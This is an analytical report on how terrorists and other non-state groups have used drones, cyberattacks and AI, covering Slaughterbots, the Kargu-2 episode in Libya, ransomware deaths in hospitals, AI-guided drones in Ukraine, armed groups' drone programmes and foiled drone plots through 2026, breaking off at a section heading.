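Researchers had begun to warn about autonomous drones while Islamic State's pilots were still steering every drone by hand. The best-known warning was "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, released with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in November 2017, the month diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill their assigned targets, first politicians and then students targeted for their opinions, and nobody can work out who sent them. Russell says at the end that the technologies already existed and only needed combining.

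Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, answered in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that somebody could build one crude drone of this kind, but he doubted the mass attack, which in his view rested on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise an attack on that scale. He thought these ranged from doubtful to fanciful. Russell and three colleagues replied that cheap weapons tend to spread and that Scharre trusted defences too much.

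By December 2026 there was no publicly confirmed attack like the one in the film. Scharre has been right so far about terrorists, who have shown no sign of being able to launch thousands of autonomous drones at once. His first point has held up less well, because Russia and Ukraine now make small attack drones in enormous numbers, though not the face-hunting kind, and the Russian drone that killed three people at a gas station in July 2026 chose its own target. The film gave no date, so it can't be said to have failed as a forecast, but this also makes its warning hard to learn from.

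### Two reports on the malicious use of AI

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, was more useful because it specified a time frame. Its 26 authors, from Oxford, Cambridge, the AI company OpenAI and elsewhere, looked at technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, make some new ones possible, and change what a typical attack looked like. Among physical threats, they described terrorists repurposing commercial drones and vehicles, swarms controlled by one person, and automated weapons that gave unskilled people the abilities of skilled ones.

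Five years later, in February 2023, there was still no publicly confirmed terrorist attack with an autonomous drone. Terrorists had repurposed commercial drones, but Islamic State had done that before the report came out, without AI. The prediction that AI would take over skilled work in cyberattacks has proved much more accurate, though slower to come true than the five-year period might suggest. The report was also right that AI would reduce the need for skill, but its physical examples were machines that aim or navigate for the attacker, whereas the first form of AI to reach terrorists was a chatbot that answers questions.

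*Algorithms and Terrorism*, a report by the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), covered similar ground but dealt only with terrorists. UNICRI formally launched it at an event that Digital Watch, which tracks digital policy, listed for the UN's counter-terrorism week in June 2021. Koithara (2025), in *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely', calls for urgent action*, wrongly presented it as a new report from May 2025.

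The UN report came out in 2021, 17 months before ChatGPT, and looked ahead to how terrorists might use AI in cyberattacks, physical attacks and propaganda. It acknowledged that there was no clear evidence of terrorist groups using AI directly. A reader who misdated it to 2025 would wrongly think that the UN had weighed the evidence on chatbots and found terrorist use of AI likely. By December 2026 attackers were using AI to plan violence, which bears out the report's general warning. The report also raised the more futuristic possibility of terrorists using face recognition to target people with drones, but there is no confirmed case of this.

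### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Some believe that an autonomous drone had already attacked people by the time the UN launched that report. In March 2020, forces allied with Libya's internationally recognised government drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who was trying to take Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the retreat in a report to the Security Council, sent with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Most of the argument is about one paragraph, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

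News coverage treated this as a milestone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) suggested that, if confirmed, it would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on machine learning. Axios added that it was unclear whether the drone had killed anybody, although the panel implied that it had. The New York Times also hedged in its headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021).

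The paragraph doesn't support a firmer claim, because the word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone hit the convoys. The panel also wrote that the weapons engaged their targets "remotely", which suggests an operator. Programming a drone to attack without a data link doesn't prove that it chose its target, because a person may have picked the target before the link was cut, which would be AI-assisted guidance. The panel gave no account of a particular strike with a time, a victim and a record of what the software did.

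The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial is weak evidence because STM would have issued it either way. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, calls the episode a "possible use" of autonomous weapons, and the published evidence supports no stronger claim. Data from the drone or testimony from its operators could settle the matter, but neither has become public.

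The Libyan case would be weak evidence about terrorists even if the strongest reading were correct. The drone came from a Turkish arms company, government-aligned forces used it, and it attacked soldiers in a civil war. It also did not quickly start the new era of warfare that Axios thought possible. More than six years passed between the fighting outside Tripoli and the gas station attack in Zaporizhzhia.

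## Cyberattacks on public services by non-state groups, 2000 to 2024

Predictions of terrorist cyberattacks are older than the warnings about autonomous drones, and so far they have been less accurate. Between 2000 and 2024, non-state attackers used computers to spill sewage, stop a fuel pipeline and delay care for hospital patients, some of whom died. The attackers were mostly criminals, activists with links to governments and, in one case, an aggrieved former contractor. Terrorist groups achieved very little. No published evidence suggests that AI played a part in any of the attacks described here.

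### The wave that did not come

Cyberterrorism usually means attacking computers to harm or frighten civilians for a political cause. James Lewis, a former US technology official, first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995, according to OODA Loop. The idea became much more popular after 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda had just carried out a surprise attack, and exercises had already exposed apparent weaknesses in American military and energy networks. Many people also distrusted computers, and some politicians, officials and security companies stood to gain from the alarm.

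Six days after the September 11 attacks, eWeek's *No Cyberattacks Yet, But Theyre Coming* (2001) reported that experts expected a "tidal wave" of hacking once the United States retaliated. Some of the first hackers to act were angry at the terrorists. The Social Science Research Council's *Is Cyber Terror Next?* describes a group of about 60 people, led by a 21-year-old security worker from Ohio, who defaced hundreds of websites and attacked Iranian, Afghan and Palestinian targets.

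In about 2004 a US law-enforcement official told Congress that terrorist groups would develop or hire hackers, particularly to accompany large physical attacks. Defense One's *Why Haven't Terrorists Hit the US with a Devastating Cyber Attack?* (2018) revisited that testimony and found that jihadists had used the internet to recruit, incite and share expertise, but had never carried out a devastating cyberattack. The Atlantic Council reviewed a separate set of 2001 forecasts a decade after they were made and called them generally well thought through, though none of the worst predictions had come true.

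Schneier (2018), in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, quotes three possible reasons why terrorists have not carried out a major cyberattack: cyberattacks lack the carnage they want, a group can find it hard to prove it was responsible, and terrorists may not have the ability. The second reason seems weak, because groups claim attacks all the time, including some they had nothing to do with. The lack of carnage helps to explain why terrorists prefer bombs, but a city without power or water would surely have been dramatic enough. Lack of ability has the most evidence, much of it from the case of Islamic State.

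### Islamic State's hackers

Islamic State had more money, recruits and publicity than earlier jihadist groups, so it was a good test of whether those resources would produce capable hackers. *The Risks Posed by Jihadist Hackers*, an earlier Combating Terrorism Center assessment, found that jihadist hackers mostly defaced poorly secured websites. Its forecast that they would probably continue to have little impact in the near term proved largely accurate.

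In March 2015 a group calling itself the Islamic State Hacking Division published a "hit list" of American military personnel. War on the Rocks reports that the names and addresses came from Google searches, not from hacking. The next month, hackers using the name CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5 Monde off the air. This was probably the most damaging cyberattack ever credited to Islamic State. But French investigators attributed it to APT28, a Russian hacking group that Western governments link to the country's military intelligence.

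At least one data theft was real, and it is Islamic State's best-known successful hack. Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the details of about 1,300 American military and government employees and gave them to the group, which published them in August 2015. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The list could lead to violence only if a sympathiser used it to find and kill someone, and there is no publicly confirmed case of that.

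The Program on Extremism's *Doxing and Defacements* (2019) examined several US prosecutions of Islamic State's hackers and found that very few of the hackers had advanced skills. Court cases are a biased sample, since the best hackers may never be caught. But uncaught experts who wanted to cause destruction would presumably have caused some, and no such case has yet been confirmed.

### Sewage in Maroochy Shire

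In 2000, Vitek Boden, a man in Australia, did more physical damage with a computer than Islamic State's hackers are known to have done. He had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, and the local council had turned him down for a job. Over about three months he repeatedly interfered with the system, releasing some 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. A court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2001.

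Nobody is known to have fallen seriously ill, but an environmental official quoted in Tofino Security's *Case Profile* said that marine life died and the creek turned black. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, which draws on the court record, describe a deliberate attack by "a knowledgeable person". Boden had worked on the system he attacked, so the case is good evidence of what an insider can do but not of what a stranger can.

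### Why pumps and switches are harder than files

Thieves can use customer records from any company in much the same way, and software that locks files works on most office networks. Physical plants vary more. Two waterworks may have different machinery, layouts and safety limits, so some of the engineering knowledge an intruder needs applies to only one site. Operators can also still take over by hand. Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, writes in Lawfare that most computer systems are not designed to cause physical damage.

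Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid show that attacking a grid takes a lot of work, even for a government. In December 2015 hackers disconnected substations at three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) attributes the operation to a "highly structured and resourced actor" that may have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks. Nobody has published the size of the team, but one person could hardly have done it alone.

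Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, counts 19 months of work from the first emails to the blackout. The hackers spent about 14 of those months learning to operate the equipment. He attributes the attack to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence and one of the world's most skilled hacking groups. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but had not acted on it, so the hackers were lucky to get as far as they did.

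Sandworm attacked again a year later, hitting a substation near Kyiv. This attack was more ambitious but no faster to prepare, and Maschmeyer puts the total preparation at 31 months. The new software could in theory have damaged equipment, but that part failed because the hackers made a basic error. The staff had learned from 2015 and restored power in 75 minutes, while most people were asleep.

If every Ukrainian customer had lost power for the full six hours in 2015, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. The attack on Moore County, North Carolina, which involved no hacking, cut off 45,000 customers. Repairs took up to four days, which gives an upper limit of about 4.3 million customer-hours. Both figures are too high because power came back in stages, but the Moore County attackers, who are unknown and had no confirmed government support, may well have caused the larger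 loss.

Maschmeyer concludes from these and other cases that cyber operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much strategic use. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that this leaves out several key factors. They disagree mostly about what governments gain, but an attack can hurt people even if it gains a government nothing. The evidence that these attacks are difficult is also stronger than the evidence that utilities can recover from them quickly. Ukraine's operators could work their old equipment by hand, and a more automated utility with fewer staff might take longer to recover.

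### Oldsmar and the self-described activists

In February 2021, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that somebody had hacked into the water treatment plant in the town of Oldsmar and raised the level of lye, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, more than a hundredfold. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials said the public had never been in danger, because the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and alarms would have gone off first (KPBS, 2021).

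Oldsmar became a standard example in Congress of the threat to American infrastructure. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who had been city manager at the time of the incident, called it a "non-event" caused by user error, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). He said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it. The FBI was more cautious, telling CyberScoop for *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion.

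An attack is still possible, and the sheriff's office told CyberScoop that the case was still open. But nobody has named a suspect or published evidence of a hacker, and the water industry's information-sharing centre had suggested early on that a typing mistake could explain the numbers. Oldsmar should not count as a confirmed attack, although the unconfirmed story influenced policy for two years.

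Later intrusions at water utilities are better documented. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers disabled equipment from an Israeli company at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and displayed an anti-Israel message. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. Soon afterwards a similar intrusion in the west of Ireland left about 180 households without water for two days. In January 2024 a tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, and a group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of itself tampering with controls.

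Neither group was as independent as it claimed. The US government says that CyberAv3ngers is a cover name for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which would make Aliquippa a state attack. In 2024 the security company Mandiant linked the Russian group to Sandworm, and in December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded it. The group may still be separate enough from the Russian state to count as non-state, but its attacks are not a good measure of what independent activists can do.

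The direct harm from these three incidents was small, and the worst confirmed outcome was two days without water. But attackers much less skilled than the team that blacked out parts of Ukraine seem able to break into small utilities. The public record is probably incomplete. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public compilation of incidents existed, and utilities have little reason to disclose break-ins.

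### Colonial Pipeline

Attacks on office computers can cause more disruption than attacks on industrial equipment such as pumps. Sandworm's most damaging operation in Ukraine was NotPetya, which destroyed data on office computers in 2017. Maschmeyer finds that it took six months to prepare and measurably reduced Ukraine's national income, though it spread far beyond the intended victims.

In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company's pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The ransomware hit Colonial's business network, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, then restarted it five days later. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying.

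Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department later recovered $2.3 million. DarkSide said it had wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. The criminals could stop the pipeline without knowing how pipelines work, because the company shut it down itself as a precaution. For the same reason, they could not control how long it stayed shut or make it leak or explode.

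### Ransomware in hospitals

The strongest evidence that cyberattacks by non-state groups kill people comes from hospitals. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health counted 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 44 percent of which disrupted care. The yearly number rose from 43 to 91 over that period.

Deaths are harder to count, because hospital patients die every day and no death certificate lists ransomware as the cause. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, the economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks that affected 163 US hospitals, using records from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals can turn new patients away once an attack starts, which would distort any comparison, so they concentrated on patients who were already in hospital that day. They measured how much more death rates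 rose among those patients than among similar patients at hospitals that had not been attacked.

The published version of the study puts the increase in deaths in hospital at 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate from the earlier research that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in the six years. The total for all patients would be higher.

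These numbers warrant some caution. In the working paper, the increase was 21 percent with one comparison group and 36 percent with another, and the lower figure was only marginally significant. McGlave and colleagues also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps that measure was too noisy to show the effect, or perhaps some of the extra deaths were of very ill patients who would otherwise have died soon afterwards, at home or in a hospice. However, deaths rose more, by 36 to 55 percent, in attacks that visibly delayed care or diverted ambulances, as one would expect if the attacks were responsible. Ransomware has very probably killed patients in the United States, but the number is uncertain.

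In June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals (SC Media UK, *Synnovis 2024 Attack 'Contributing Factor' in Patient Death*, 2025). The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and services did not fully recover until December (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). One patient died unexpectedly, and the hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result (Digital Health News, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). Health workers separately recorded two cases of severe harm and 11 of moderate harm.

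In September 2020, ransomware closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's university hospital in Germany, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city. She died, and prosecutors considered a homicide case but concluded they could not show the delay had killed her.

### Skill without the motive, motive without the skill

The attackers in Düsseldorf had apparently meant to extort the university. *When Hospitals Go Dark* (xoelrdgz, 2026) recounts that when the police told them patients' lives were at risk, they handed over the decryption keys and asked for nothing more. A terrorist would have had no reason to do that. Criminals want to be paid, and a mass-casualty attack would bring them far more police attention and no extra money.

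Criminals continued to attack hospitals, and test results that arrive too late are just as dangerous to a patient when the attacker wants money. But the attacker's motive affects how bad an attack is likely to get. An extortionist has a reason to end the disruption once the victim pays, whereas someone who wanted to kill might time it for the worst moment, prolong it, or combine it with a bombing.

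Terrorists have had that motive for decades but lacked the skill, which they could have tried to buy. Ransomware developers rent their software to other criminals, so an attacker does not need to write any. The FBI feared that terrorist groups would hire criminals for destructive cyberattacks, but there is no publicly confirmed case up to 2024. One likely reason is that a group would have to reveal itself to strangers who might cheat it or inform on it, and those strangers would risk terrorism charges. Renting ransomware also does not provide the engineering knowledge needed to damage a plant. AI agents, which criminals were using for intrusions by 2025, could remove the need to trust a hired hacker.

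## The war in Ukraine and the spread of drone technology to armed groups, 2022 to 2026

Small drones became the main weapon in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports an estimate by Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Over the same years, insurgents, jihadists and drug cartels also armed drones. They have copied much of the hardware and tactics used in Ukraine, but there is far less evidence that they have copied the AI.

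### What AI does in the war's drones

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Both armies jam these signals, so many drones lose contact before they arrive. AI-assisted guidance can help a drone find its way despite the jamming and keep it on course for a target the pilot has already picked.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers learned to operate such a drone in between half an hour and a day, whereas they had previously needed many hours of flying.

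These numbers are rough because they come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and not from a controlled trial. They also reflect the jamming in Ukraine. Software that takes over when the radio link is lost helps most where pilots lose the link constantly, so it would probably improve an attacker's chances much less in a peaceful city. The reduction in training is more likely to apply there.

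In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny part of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and described this as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That seems too high, because if half the drones became three or four times as likely to hit and the total number stayed the same, hits would rise to 2 to 2.5 times the old level.

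Machines that chose their own targets were still very rare in 2025. Bondar found that people continued to make the decision to attack, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached a similar view that June. Even when a Ukrainian assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 used only drones and ground robots, people steered every machine remotely.

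By late 2026 this had begun to change. The evidence includes the Russian drone that picked its own target at a gas station in July and Russia's 2 December strike on Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Summarising an investigation by a Ukrainian news outlet, Kryzhanivska (2026) adds in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. It is unclear from her account whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their targets or only navigated by themselves. She also cites a Ukrainian analyst who believes Russia is using daytime attacks on the city to test and calibrate its guidance software.

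In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within a few years.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled into the country in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those were destroyed. According to the security service, pilots controlled the drones remotely, and software flew some of them along a planned route after they lost their signal.

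Paterson and Khalil call the operation a "blueprint" for attacks both inside and outside war zones. That is fair of the idea, which anybody could read about the next day, but the execution is much harder to copy. A professional intelligence service ran people, premises and vehicles inside an enemy country for many months without being caught, and a wartime state supplied the weapons and trained the pilots. A terrorist organisation attempting something on this scale would have to trust dozens of people, any of whom might talk, and would give the police far more to notice than a lone attacker would.

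### What governments told the United Nations

The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) is the broadest official survey of how armed groups get drones. The UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) produced it with Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons to their suppliers. The researchers sent 47 questions to every UN member state, held a three-day consultation, interviewed outside specialists and added evidence from Conflict Armament Research's field investigations.

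Only 21 states, about one in nine UN members, had answered by the February 2023 cut-off. The answers were voluntary, and the researchers did not verify them. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates funded the work. Houthi drones had attacked two of the three, so the funders had a reason to want the threat taken seriously.

States in the study most often reported that groups had bought drones commercially, trafficked them, or made or modified them illegally. The most common use was surveillance, followed by disruption of critical infrastructure such as energy and transport sites. Few states had seen groups arm drones, and swarm attacks were among the rarest uses. Incidents also occurred in countries without an armed conflict. The study discusses AI mainly as a future concern.

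UNOCT also cites a UN expert who found in 2020 that at least 20 non-state groups had obtained drones, and a later review that put the number at 65. Different researchers made the two counts, so some of the increase may come from better counting. The survey's main weakness is its age, since respondents answered it before Hamas's attack of October 2023 and before Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in large numbers.

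### Groups with a state behind them

More than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Iran has armed or assisted the groups there with the most advanced drones.

Hezbollah became interested in drones when Israel was using them against it. In 1997 its fighters ambushed and killed 12 Israeli soldiers, having reportedly intercepted video from Israeli surveillance drones. Iran then supplied aircraft and expertise, and in the 2006 war Hezbollah sent armed drones into Israel, which shot them down. By October 2024 some were getting through, including one that killed four soldiers at a training base and another that damaged a home for the elderly in Herzliya without injuring anyone. The war in Ukraine has apparently influenced the group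 too. *Above the Battlefield* (Gamba, 2025) reports that Hezbollah has turned Soviet-era surveillance drones into missiles, as Ukraine did early in the war.

The Houthis assemble drones in Yemen using Iranian designs, parts and training. In January 2022 they attacked Abu Dhabi, killing three workers at an oil depot and starting a fire at the international airport. In July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, well over 1,500 kilometres from Yemen. No group without a state supplier has come close to that range. Long range does not by itself require AI, because a drone can follow a pre-set route.

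Some of the worst harm to civilians has come from a group outside Iran's network. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher, Sudan, killed more than 70 people. Local medics blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army. The group flies military drones that are not sold to the public. The United Arab Emirates denies accusations of arming the group.

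Hamas studied Israeli drones that had crashed or been shot down in Gaza, and later received Iranian help. But for its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, it used more than 100 modified commercial drones, according to Paterson and Khalil. Some attacked surveillance equipment along the border, which delayed the Israeli response, and others dropped munitions on soldiers, first responders and civilians. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people that day, mostly with guns and at close range. Nobody has published a reliable count of those killed by drones, but the drones' main effect was to help the gunmen enter Israel.

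Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, suggested that Russia had trained Hamas or that Hamas had imitated Russian tactics. It is quite possible that Hamas imitated them, since footage from Ukraine was widely available online. Budanov's word alone is weak evidence that Russia trained Hamas, because he was fighting Russia and had an interest in linking it to the attack.

### Bought in shops and built in workshops

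Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, produced many of its own drones. Paterson and Khalil report that it had a dedicated drone unit and production facilities with 3D printers. It could run these because it had governed much of Idlib province, in north-western Syria, for years. UNOCT attributes to the group a 2022 drone attack on a church that killed two people, but warns that responsibility for some of the attacks it lists is disputed.

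In a far deadlier attack in October 2023, drones bombed a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, where cadets had gathered with their families. The Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead, including 31 women and five children. The low average death toll in non-state drone attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many people drones can kill when they reach a crowd. No one has claimed responsibility for the attack, and there is no published evidence that the attackers used AI.

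In Myanmar, hundreds of armed groups have fought the military since it seized power in February 2021. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the global conflict monitor ACLED, counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by these groups at over 600 places. ACLED treats several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes during ground battles, so the true number of strikes is higher.

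Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, writes that the groups first ordered commercial drones online, brought them across the Thai and Chinese borders, and learned from videos and downloaded manuals. Later they assembled their own from commercial parts. Arnold also stresses conditions unrelated to technology: widespread public support, long borders and a great deal of territory outside the military's control. He cites a BBC estimate that the military had stable control of only 21 percent of the country by late 2024.

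UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has also studied drone use in Myanmar. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) examined which groups fly drones there, where, against what and with what effect, and how the groups build and modify them. They found that Myanmar has one of the world's highest rates of drone use by non-state groups. They attribute the rapid spread to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, informal networks for sharing it and improvised production, and do not list AI as a factor.

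The advantage didn't last. Myanmar's military set up its own drone force with Chinese and Russian help, jammed its opponents' drones and asked China to block their supplies. According to ACLED, the price of most drones doubled after 2023, and one small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* recorded 55 drone strike events in the first eight weeks of 2026, 40 of them by the military.

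Most of the recorded harm to civilians in Myanmar comes from the military, whose drones had killed at least 158 civilians by mid-2025, according to ACLED. Resistance groups have also harmed civilians. In November 2023 the military jammed a resistance drone carrying a bomb, and it crashed into a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk. In February 2026 the military accused resistance groups of a drone attack on a passenger aircraft at Myitkyina airport, but this remains one side's allegation.

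Jihadist groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, also rely on commercial drones. *From the Middle East to the Sahel* (Muresan, 2026) cites ACLED data showing more than 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, since 2023. The same data link Islamic State's West Africa Province to 16 drone incidents since 2024, ten of them attacks. The groups have dropped explosives on soldiers and civilians, but Muresan gives no total for civilian casualties. In early 2026, Islamic State claimed a drone attack on the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger.

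Muresan argues that knowledge of drones reached the Sahel from the Middle East, mostly through encrypted channels and partly through a few veteran fighters. Her argument is reasonable for the West African branch of Islamic State, which has received advice on drones from the central organisation. It is weaker for JNIM, which she says mainly adapted commercial drones through trial and error. Groups that can buy drones and watch videos of the war in Ukraine may not need outside instruction.

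Mexico's cartels also buy commercial drones and arm them. The Mexican army counted 260 drone attacks in the first eight months of 2023, far more than the 22 that Haugstvedt recorded. Many attacks on remote villages presumably never reach the news reports that international databases depend on. Cartels have used drones against soldiers, police and each other, and their bombing has helped drive villagers in Michoacán and Guerrero from their homes. Gunmen had emptied villages before, but drones let the cartels do this from a distance.

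### AI guidance outside armies

Gamba writes that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State now use drones with AI-assisted modifications for surveillance and strikes. If this is correct, AI-assisted guidance has already spread widely among armed groups. But she does not identify an attack, a recovered drone or an investigation that would confirm it. Her statement also covers quite different uses, since software that sorts surveillance pictures, for instance, does not guide a weapon.

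The better-documented cases mostly involve human pilots. According to ACLED's interviews in Myanmar, when the military cuts the link between pilot and drone, the drone crashes, flies home or hovers until its battery runs out. Drones with working AI guidance for the last part of the flight would be less vulnerable to this. Muresan's account of the Sahel mentions no AI guidance either. Boko Haram's reported use of chatbots isn't evidence of AI guidance, since chatbots don't steer drones.

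Non-state groups have therefore certainly used remote-controlled drones and drones on pre-set routes. Their use of AI-assisted guidance is plausible, and Gamba asserts it, but there is little public evidence. No case of a non-state group using autonomous target selection has yet been publicly confirmed.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. The finding about the Zaporizhzhia drone required expert investigators, and hardly anyone does comparable work after an attack in rural Mali or Myanmar. A group could use simple guidance software for some time before outsiders noticed, though it would have little reason to hide a success it could use as propaganda.

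### What depends on territory, factories and practice

A lone actor can acquire some of the drone capability developed in these wars. Commercial drones are on sale in most countries, and footage from Ukraine has widely shown what they can do. People with drone experience can also travel. Gamba reports that the Russian Imperial Movement, a white supremacist organisation, has run paramilitary camps in Russia and eastern Ukraine and flown cheap drones in the war. A veteran of such a unit would bring home practical skills that others could not learn from a video.

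The experience, territory and money behind a large drone attack are much harder to pass on than the technology. In November 2024, resistance groups in Myanmar attacked an air base and an army base at Meiktila with 24 drones. ACLED reports that they had planned for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack. The fighters were experienced, and they had territory to practise in and supporters to pay for the losses. A lone actor in a city has no such territory or supporters, and could lose their only drone in a single failed test.

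Bondar found that Ukrainian companies save time and money by building AI guidance on open-source software, but they also need a steady supply of fresh battlefield data to keep their systems accurate as the enemy adapts. She reports that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software take far longer to copy. A small group could write cruder software, which might be good enough against a target that isn't trying to hide.

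A group that bought or stole a finished system would avoid the programming and testing. In UNOCT's survey, theft, loss and capture were the least reported ways for groups to acquire drones. But the states answered the survey by early 2023, when there were few AI-guided drones to steal. If Ukraine came close to its goal for 2025, it bought about a million AI-guided drones that year, and Russia has been making its own.

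## Drone plots against civilians outside war zones, 2020 to 2026

By December 2026, no extremist was publicly confirmed to have killed anyone with a drone in a country at peace. Police stopped most of the known plots before a drone left the ground, and no published evidence suggests that AI guided a drone in any of them. Paterson and Khalil list many of the cases. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, adds others.

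| Date and place | Alleged target | Stage reached | How it came to light | Legal steps | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, Pennsylvania | Electricity substation | Modified drone crashed nearby | Discovery of the wreck | No publicly known suspect | None reported |
| January 2023, Coventry, England | None specified; drone meant for Islamic State abroad | Prototype | Police search of a home | Conviction and life sentence | None reported |
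| October 2024, Phoenix, Arizona | Pride parade | Planning | FBI investigation | Terrorism charges against a 17-year-old | None reported |
| November 2024, Nashville, Tennessee | Electricity substation | Drone ready; supposed explosive came from the FBI | Informants and undercover agents | Guilty plea, September 2025 | None reported |
| October 2025, Antwerp, Belgium | Prime minister and other politicians | Parts and plans | Police searches | Arrests | None reported |
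| November 2025, Queensland, Australia | None named | Explosive device mounted on a drone | Counter-terrorism operation | Seven arrests | None reported |
| June 2026, Washington, DC | Officials and crowd at a White House event | Guns and maps; no armed drone reported | A mother's call to police | Eight men indicted | None reported |

Consumer drones use built-in software to stay steady, but court papers rarely describe it. "None reported" therefore doesn't prove that the drones had no automation.

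### From a crashed drone to an armed one
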